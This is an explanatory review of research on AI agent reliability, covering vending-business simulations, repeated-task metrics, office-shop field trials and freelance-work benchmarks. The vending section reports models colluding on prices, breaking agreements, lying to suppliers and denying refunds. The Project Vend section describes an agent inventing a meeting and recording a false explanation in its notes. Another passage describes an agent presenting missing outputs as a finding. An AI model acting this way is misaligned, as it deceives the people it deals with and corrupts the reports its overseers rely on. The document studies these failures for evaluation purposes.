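
Many of these breakdowns seem better explained by a wrong conclusion that the agent never revised than by running out of memory. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context window had filled, and across nine models the date the window filled had almost no correlation with the date sales stopped.

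The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where it competed with two other models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Competition affects prices, so the $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores or the human estimate, but models still appear to have plenty of room for improvement.

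### Profit at someone else's expense

Goal-drift experiments test whether agents abandon their assigned goal, but agents can also cause trouble by pursuing it too hard, as they did in the competitive vending test. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three models charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

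Opus 5 broke more agreements than its rivals. TechFeed, a Japanese digest of the same coverage, reports 11 for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere, and it ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds. It also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices.

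This conduct isn't necessary for a good score. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its source is Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, and he was citing Andon Labs. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models and earned less. Because the models in these comparisons also differ in ability, the results can't show how much honesty lowers earnings.

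It is also uncertain how an agent would behave outside the simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established whether models can separate a test from real business the way people separate a video game from life. Someone who asks an agent to negotiate an internet bill should probably tell it not to lie to the provider.

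### Failing to revise a plan that works

Agents in newer tests seldom collapse as early agents did, but they can keep following a mediocre plan. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. Every visit to a machine cost money, and stock could expire. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that based its orders on the last 30 days of sales and restocked weekly.

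| Operator | Average final assets, in yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Simple program | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

All 15 runs by the five models made a profit, a clear improvement on the original Vending-Bench. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. GPT-6.1 Sol's computation cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's, and it made 2.9 times the profit. The five models don't include the strongest from every company, and all the runs took place in the same simulated world.

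Daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, even though the agents had months of sales data by then. Demand and stock had also changed, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. Individual cases are more revealing. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse had. It corrected the order after an error message, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. In one Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times. When it placed the last order, it already had 2,158 unsold units of one of the products, and it bought 80 more.

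GLM-5.3-Flash fixed the immediate error each time without changing the procedure that produced it. This might be harder for a user to notice than a breakdown, because the agent keeps working and the results look acceptable. Comparing the agent with a simple program helps reveal the problem. If a spreadsheet listing the three cheapest internet plans would save the user more money than the agent does, the agent's steady activity isn't worth much.

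### People, surprises and consequences

Equations simulate the customers in these businesses. In the original Vending-Bench, a language model wrote the suppliers' emails and estimated how strongly sales would respond to prices. Shi and colleagues used six months of records from 99 real machines, which makes the simulated demand more realistic, but they chose the response to price changes themselves and didn't validate it. Neither simulation tests how an agent handles customers who flatter it or invent a sad story to get a discount. When Anthropic put an agent in charge of a real office shop, employees talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss.

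Simulations also include only the events their designers put in, however many days they run. A late delivery or a dishonest supplier is difficult to handle, but the designers have given the agent the tools to respond. Outside a simulation, a user may move house, lose a job or fall out with the friend who shares the internet bill, and the agent may receive no message about it.

Opus 5 could break 11 agreements and still finish first because the simulation ended after a year, before anyone could refuse to trade with it the next year. A user whose agent lied to an internet provider to save $23 a month would still need that provider's help when the line failed.

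## Experiments on repeating the same task reliably

A simulated business is one long task that researchers can run only a few times. Many of the tasks a user gives a persistent agent are shorter and recur, like reading the internet bill every month. The user needs to know whether an agent that read October's bill correctly will also read November's correctly, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

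### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their attempts. The first has a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt. The second always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. If both try every task eight times, the first succeeds on all eight attempts for 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the tasks, while the second succeeds on all eight for 90% of them.

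Researchers use pass^k to mean the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, then pass^k is the average of pₜᵏ over all the tasks. An agent with an average success rate of p can have a pass^k anywhere between pᵏ and p, and the range widens as k grows. If the average is 99%, the chance that 120 monthly bill checks all go right could be anywhere from 30% to 99%.

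The second agent is usually easier to work with, because its user soon learns which tasks not to give it. But if the user badly needs the tenth task done, the first agent is better, since it will probably succeed on a second try.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents and introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while looking up and changing records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so a conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail version has a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can change it. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8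 in retail was below 25%.

Raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k gives a biased estimate of pass^k. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 trials, squaring 0.8 gives a 64% chance of two successes in a row. The unbiased estimate is 60%, because six of the ten possible pairs of trials contain no failure. In general, with c successes in n trials, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n.

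### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. The final version of their reliability study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. The second was the airline version of τ-bench, which the researchers cut from 50 tasks to 26 because others had found mistakes in the rest.

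Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists some of these mistakes, such as wrong passenger details in the answer key and cancellations marked as correct even though the airline's policy forbids them. The mistakes had a large effect on scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 52.8% of attempts at the original 50 tasks and 71.8% of attempts at the remaining 26.

The researchers turned off random token selection in the models that allowed it. Results still varied because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are. An agent that performs best with random token selection may vary more than this study found.

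The study divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when nothing has changed. Robustness is whether it copes with new wording, new data formats and broken tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence helps a user tell good results from bad ones. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

### The same request again

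The measure of outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The study averages this score over all tasks.

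The first draft of the study had a mistake in this formula, which four readers noticed. The faulty version scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same result. The 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first reported was therefore, in effect, the share of tasks with five identical results. That share is reasonable to measure, but it isn't comparable with the corrected scores.

The corrected scores are on the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, with more detail on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and *Provider* page for Google. The last column below, calculated from the corrected scores, shows the chance that an agent that has just succeeded on a task would succeed on it again.

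| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |
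| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 95% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency on GAIA because Gemini usually succeeds on every attempt at a task, while Haiku usually fails on every attempt. The last column distinguishes them by dividing pass^2 by the single-attempt success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses a similar ratio with three attempts instead of two.

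GPT-5.5 is the most worrying of the newer models here. It answers 63% of GAIA questions correctly on a single attempt, but would get only about 50% right twice in a row. Averaged over both sets of tasks, its success rate is 71.1%, far above the 46.7% of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. But outcome consistency rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and how much computation they used was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

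### New wording and broken tools

For each task, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of the request that kept all the information but had the typing errors, abbreviations and loose grammar of a hurried user. The robustness score is the success rate with the new wording divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on GAIA, meaning its success rate fell from about 79% to 70% with the reworded requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a year earlier, scored 0.69. Recent models generally did better than old ones, but the differences between models remained large.

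Rewording the task hurt agents less in τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, than in GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the task can lead to an entirely different web search. Rewording should affect a scheduled bill check least, since the harness can send the same stored instruction every month. It is more likely to cause problems when the user types a request from a phone.

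Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was milder than it sounds. The researchers' software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. In a task with 20 calls, the agent would have about a one in three chance of meeting any error. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a provider's website being down all evening.

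### Confidence that tracks failure, or doesn't

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and scored its answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

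A user needs both. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every job and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which jobs to check.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but changes in discrimination were mixed. On GAIA, Google's Flash model rose from 0.63 to 0.79 on calibration between versions 2.5 and 3.5, while its discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. OpenAI's models improved in discrimination on the airline tasks, from 0.57 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.72 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Even at 0.72, a user would still check many good results and trust some bad ones.

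Some of the improvement in calibration may have come from agents succeeding more often rather than from better estimates of their own chances. For example, an agent that always reports 90% confidence is off by 73 points if it succeeds 17% of the time. If a later version still reports 90% but succeeds 80% of the time, it is off by only 10 points. Higher success rates can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA, so some models must have learned to report lower confidence. But most models were still severely overconfident on the airline tasks.

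### Fewer broken rules

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o also checked the records of each run for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without permission, getting an amount of money wrong, skipping an identity check, and letting the customer talk the agent out of a policy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies that Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, broke a rule in 64% of runs. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 3%.

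This is the clearest progress in the study, and it matters to anyone whose agent can spend money. Mistakes about amounts were still the most common violation, and the violations that remained were not much milder. On a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one counts 1, Haiku's averaged 0.7 and GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, though GPT-5.5's figure rests on only about eight runs. The judge was an old language model, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unreliable.

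### How small were the gains?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in overall reliability, which they calculate by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness. The gain from the first model to the last is larger than that conclusion suggests.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17% | 80% |
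| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The rise from 0.69 to 0.85 halves the distance to a perfect score, but about four fifths of it comes from predictability, which has the same weakness as calibration. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The imaginary agent that always claims 90% confidence would go from 0.33 to 0.83 on this score just by succeeding more often. The consistency score has barely changed, and it is closer to what users ordinarily mean by reliability, which is getting the same job right again.

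Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, and the table gives some support for this view, because predictability can't rise by that much again.

### What five runs can establish

An agent that succeeds at a task 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes in five runs therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that an agent fails nearly half the time on that task. To establish a success rate above 99%, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row, and about 3,000 for 99.9%.

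Averaging over many tasks helps, but it introduces two separate sources of error. One is that the same agent gets a different score each time it takes the same test. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) is an independent study designed to measure this variation directly in agents that call tools. It repeats a test with everything held fixed, then again with matched changes to the wording, and records how much the overall score changes. If two models' scores differ by less than that amount, the difference could be due to chance.

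Princeton's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. For GPT-5.5 on the 26 airline tasks, the score from a single run would typically be about 4.5 percentage points above or below the model's average, or slightly more than one task. Averaging five runs reduces this difference to about two points.

The other source of error is the choice of tasks, and more runs don't reduce it. GPT-5.5 nearly always solves some airline tasks and rarely solves others, so a different 26 tasks could easily have given a score six or seven points higher or lower. Its outcome consistency is also uncertain by about 0.07, so the difference between its 0.83 and GPT-5.2's 0.80 on these tasks is too small to show whether consistency improved. On GAIA, which has six times as many tasks, the gap between GPT-5.5's 0.60 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.84 is much too large to be chance.

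Testing with five runs also makes an inconsistent agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds on exactly half of its attempts should score 0 for outcome consistency, but in tests of five runs it will average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly.

### Does enough ability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to use if one fails on tasks its developer can identify and the other fails anywhere. Some argue that consistency and calibration don't need separate measurement because they will improve on their own as success rates rise. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100%, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

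The objection is stronger than they acknowledge. An agent that averages 99% has a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are spread. That is probably good enough for a user who wants eight restaurant bookings. The pattern of failures still matters over hundreds of repetitions, or when a single failure would have serious consequences.

An agent can sometimes vary its route without doing any harm. The order in which it reads offers from providers A and B doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal whether it reads the old contract before or after cancelling it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, for example in brainstorming, and say users of their measures can leave the route out. Leaving it out wouldn't improve GPT-5.5's consistency score on GAIA, which is 0.61 with the route included and about 0.6 without it, because the model's results and costs vary too.

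A more serious problem is that the study covers only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. The researchers concede that other harnesses could give quite different profiles. Consistency also varies by task: Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The researchers also found that their GAIA harness had allowed agents to reach the answers, in a file on the same computer or on websites that host copies of the test. They closed these routes and reran the tests, but the incident shows how much the surrounding software can affect a score. They plan to add commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

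As of late November 2026, the tracker had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots. *Humanity's First Exam* tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it scored much lower on whole families of questions than it did on average. This suggests that the gap between average and repeated success persists in models newer than those Princeton tested.

### Every run starts afresh

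In all these experiments, the researchers reset everything between runs. The airline database returns to its original state, the agent keeps no memory of earlier runs, and each task ends within five minutes on τ-bench or ten on GAIA. These conditions make the runs comparable, but also unlike managing someone's bills for a year.

If an agent misreads October's bill as $87 and saves that figure, it will start November with the wrong number. If the bill actually rises to $78 in November, the agent will record a price cut. Such a mistake can affect every later month, but in a test that repeats the task five times it would count as only one failure in five. Memory can also help, for example when the user corrects the agent once and it never repeats the mistake. Raising a measured success rate to the twelfth power could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance of a trouble-free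 year.

The job itself also changes when the provider redesigns its bill, the user moves house, or the company behind the agent replaces the model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at intervals to catch a decline. They list three topics for future work: multi-day sessions, errors that build up gradually in an agent's stored records, and recovery after interruptions.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure this probability. Nobody has settled whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result unsafely, or what mix of requests and websites it should be expected to handle. An overall score of 0.85 is therefore not a probability, and a user can't use it to calculate how many months an agent will run before it makes a serious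 mistake.

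## Field trials and usage records of working agents

In a field trial, nobody resets the agent's surroundings between tasks, and the people it deals with aren't following a script. These trials show how agents cope with surprises and with their own earlier mistakes. It is harder to tell from them why an agent succeeded or failed, because so much changes at once.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

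By March 2025, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, the creator of the Vending-Bench simulation, to see how the simulated work would carry over to the physical world.

The agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could search the web, and it kept notes on balances and plans because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the context window. Real customers paid real money, but Andon Labs' employees posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The employees also restocked the fridge on request.

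The shop lost money. Anthropic credits the agent with quickly finding suppliers of unusual products and refusing requests for dangerous ones. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss.

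The customers also talked the agent into discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Hirzel and Jabbarvand also found programming agents departing from their plans, though no customers were pressing them to.

Many of the customers worked on language models for a living and tried to make the agent misbehave, so the losses are probably larger than an ordinary office would cause. But the customers had no serious reason to steal.

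### A meeting that never took place

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

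Eventually the agent noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had happened. It gave this explanation to its customers and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how the agent recovered. Parts of the set-up were misleading, because the agent's instructions described email when it was using Slack, but nobody has shown that this caused the episode. Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improvising actor, and the comparison fits fairly well here, because once the conversation contained a colleague and a signed contract, a human shopkeeper was a plausible character for the agent to play.

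For a persistent agent, the false note may matter more than the claim about the blazer, because when a harness loads the agent's notes, a record of an invented meeting looks the same as a record of a real one. In this case, the invented meeting happened to return the agent to normal work. But an invented note that the user had already approved a new internet contract could do real damage, and it would still be in the agent's notes the next month.

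### Which changes helped

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a second phase that went much better. By December 2025 the shop had branches in New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare. Anthropic had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but had also changed much of the harness.

| Change to the harness | What followed |
|---|---|
| The agent always has the purchase price of its stock | less risk of selling below cost |
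| The agent can create payment links | it can collect the money before ordering |
| The agent must research prices and delivery before making an offer | higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A separate agent designs and sells custom clothing and gifts | many of its products made a decent profit |
| A second agent acts as chief executive | about 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

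Anthropic says the compulsory research was one of the most effective changes, and compares it to the checklists that keep human employees from repeating common mistakes. This is plausible, because an agent with the purchase price in its context needs little judgment to avoid selling below it. But the sales figures can't show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed within a few months, while customers were starting to tire of asking for discounts. Separating the causes would require running the old model with the new tools at the same time as the new model with the old tools.

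The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was the least successful addition. It had to approve financial decisions, and it turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell and giveaways dropped by half, but store credits doubled, and a credit or refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes part of the problem to both agents running on the same model and having the same blind spots. The clothing agent did better, perhaps because it had its own job rather than checking another agent's work.

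People still had to step in when the agents faced situations that no tool covered. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to proceed until another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper also accepted one employee's claim about how a whole department had voted, and announced that a colleague named Mihir was now the real chief executive.

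These events would be hard to anticipate and write into a benchmark. They did little harm because the conversations took place in front of colleagues, one of whom happened to know about onions. Someone whose agent is negotiating an internet contract usually has no one else watching the conversation.

### A store with human employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Its agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

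Luna, the agent in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), soon made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

A later episode resembles the experiments in which compaction dropped an agent's constraints. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises a report in *Time*, the agent fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after letting the lateness continue because the staff handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory.

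New shopkeepers also order too many candles, and there is no comparison shop with a human manager and the same budget to show whether Luna orders more than a person would.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, comes closer to a controlled comparison. It has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

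| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first five rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A score of 41.3% means about 99 of the 240 projects.

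Some of this rise comes from better harnesses. For the 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own output. The first agent then revised until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out.

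The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, its 15.8% success rate would have put the cost of each successful project at about $950, while the average project was worth about $600. The actual cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but someone would also have had to sort the successful projects from the failed ones. A newer model that succeeds more often reduces both the cost per success and the amount of sorting.

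Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they finished some programming that would take a person hours. MIT researchers found something similar when they collected more than 60,000 evaluations from workers of AI output on text-based tasks from their own occupations. According to MIT Sloan, success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks were ten times longer. Under Ord's original half-life model, an agent that succeeded 65% of the time would succeed only about 1% of the time on tasks ten times as long (0.65¹⁰). METR's time horizons may work well for software, but a user can't assume an agent will manage a chore just because the chore is short.

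### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its employees' regular work, which it has argued is an underrated way to track what AI could do in real jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

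In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent could make the same mistake at home if it failed to load a provider's website and reported that the provider had no offers.

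The November round included two newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability.

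### How 41% and zero can both be right

Fable 5.2 therefore matched or beat a professional on 41% of freelance projects but satisfied Epoch on none of its tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Epoch used 11 tasks in October. If the model had a 41.3% chance of succeeding on each of 11 independent tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

Part of the difference lies in the scoring. Fable 5.2 can meet most of Epoch's requirements and still complete no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and the same ones may be hard each time, in which case the model would fail even more consistently.

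The standards also differ. An agent on the Remote Labor Index has to match one freelancer's finished work, while Epoch holds agents to the standard it sets for its own staff. The choice of standard can change the results considerably. In late 2025, models in the MIT study did "minimally sufficient" work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching the top standard never exceeded 50%, regardless of task length (Fortune, April 2026).

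The kind of work also matters. A freelance client writes down what they want and attaches the files, but much of what Epoch expects is unwritten, such as how crowded a chart may be or which of several results deserves the headline. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

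Epoch removes tasks that models have learned to do, so a score of zero on the remaining tasks doesn't mean that models do none of Epoch's work. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A personal agent's job starts out like freelance work, with a clear request such as finding a cheaper internet plan. After a few months the user expects it to know which offers aren't worth mentioning, and the job becomes more like Epoch's.

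### When agents produce more than people can read

Companies that supply agents also have records of how people use them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied their own company, where agents join Slack conversations and much of the work runs through Claude. By August 2026, agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, including code written, sales closed and contracts processed.

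Human attention became the limiting factor. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and managers now look for judgment and independence when they hire.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that each one's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better than comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, because a person's talent changes little from month to month. But people may adopt a tool just when they start a project that suits it, and the models were improving throughout. The employees also work for a company that sells agents, and they are unusually skilled at using them. Introducing agents in randomly chosen teams first would give a more reliable estimate of the effect.

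### Does approval mean trust?

Users who can't read every request from a personal agent have to let some through unchecked, either by approving them without reading them or by changing the settings so that the agent no longer asks. A company's records would show both as approvals, whether the user had good reason to trust the agent or was just tired of being asked.

Two invented users illustrate the problem. Each receives 50 requests a day and approves every request that is correct.

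| | Careless user, weaker agent | Careful user, better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that are correct | 94% | 99.4% |
| Errors the user catches | 10% | 90% |
| Requests approved | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Errors that get through | 2.7 a day | one every 33 days |

The approval rates are almost the same, but the careless user lets through about 90 times as many errors. If both users switched to automatic approval, the careless user's errors would rise only slightly, from 2.7 to 3 a day. The careful user, who has better reason to trust the agent, would go from one error every 33 days to one every three or four.

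A rise in automatic approval among experienced users is also ambiguous, because people who had bad results may have stopped using the agent. Suppose half of all new users approve 20% of their sessions automatically and the other half approve 60%, for an average of 40%. If the cautious half stops using the agent, the average rises to 60% even though the remaining users haven't changed their habits.

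How often users interrupt the agent would help distinguish the explanations. If users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often, they have probably moved from checking each action to supervising the whole job. If they approve more automatically and interrupt less, the agent may have improved or they may have stopped watching. The most direct test would be to insert harmless errors into some approval requests and count how many of those the user rejects.

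The Remote Labor Index includes a measurement of this kind for a software reviewer. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it to match human evaluators on older models and then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, it also let through 12% of the unacceptable work, so it caught at most 88%. That is close to the 90% that the earlier calculations assumed for a user's review, but so much of the work was bad that about two thirds of what the judge accepted should have failed.

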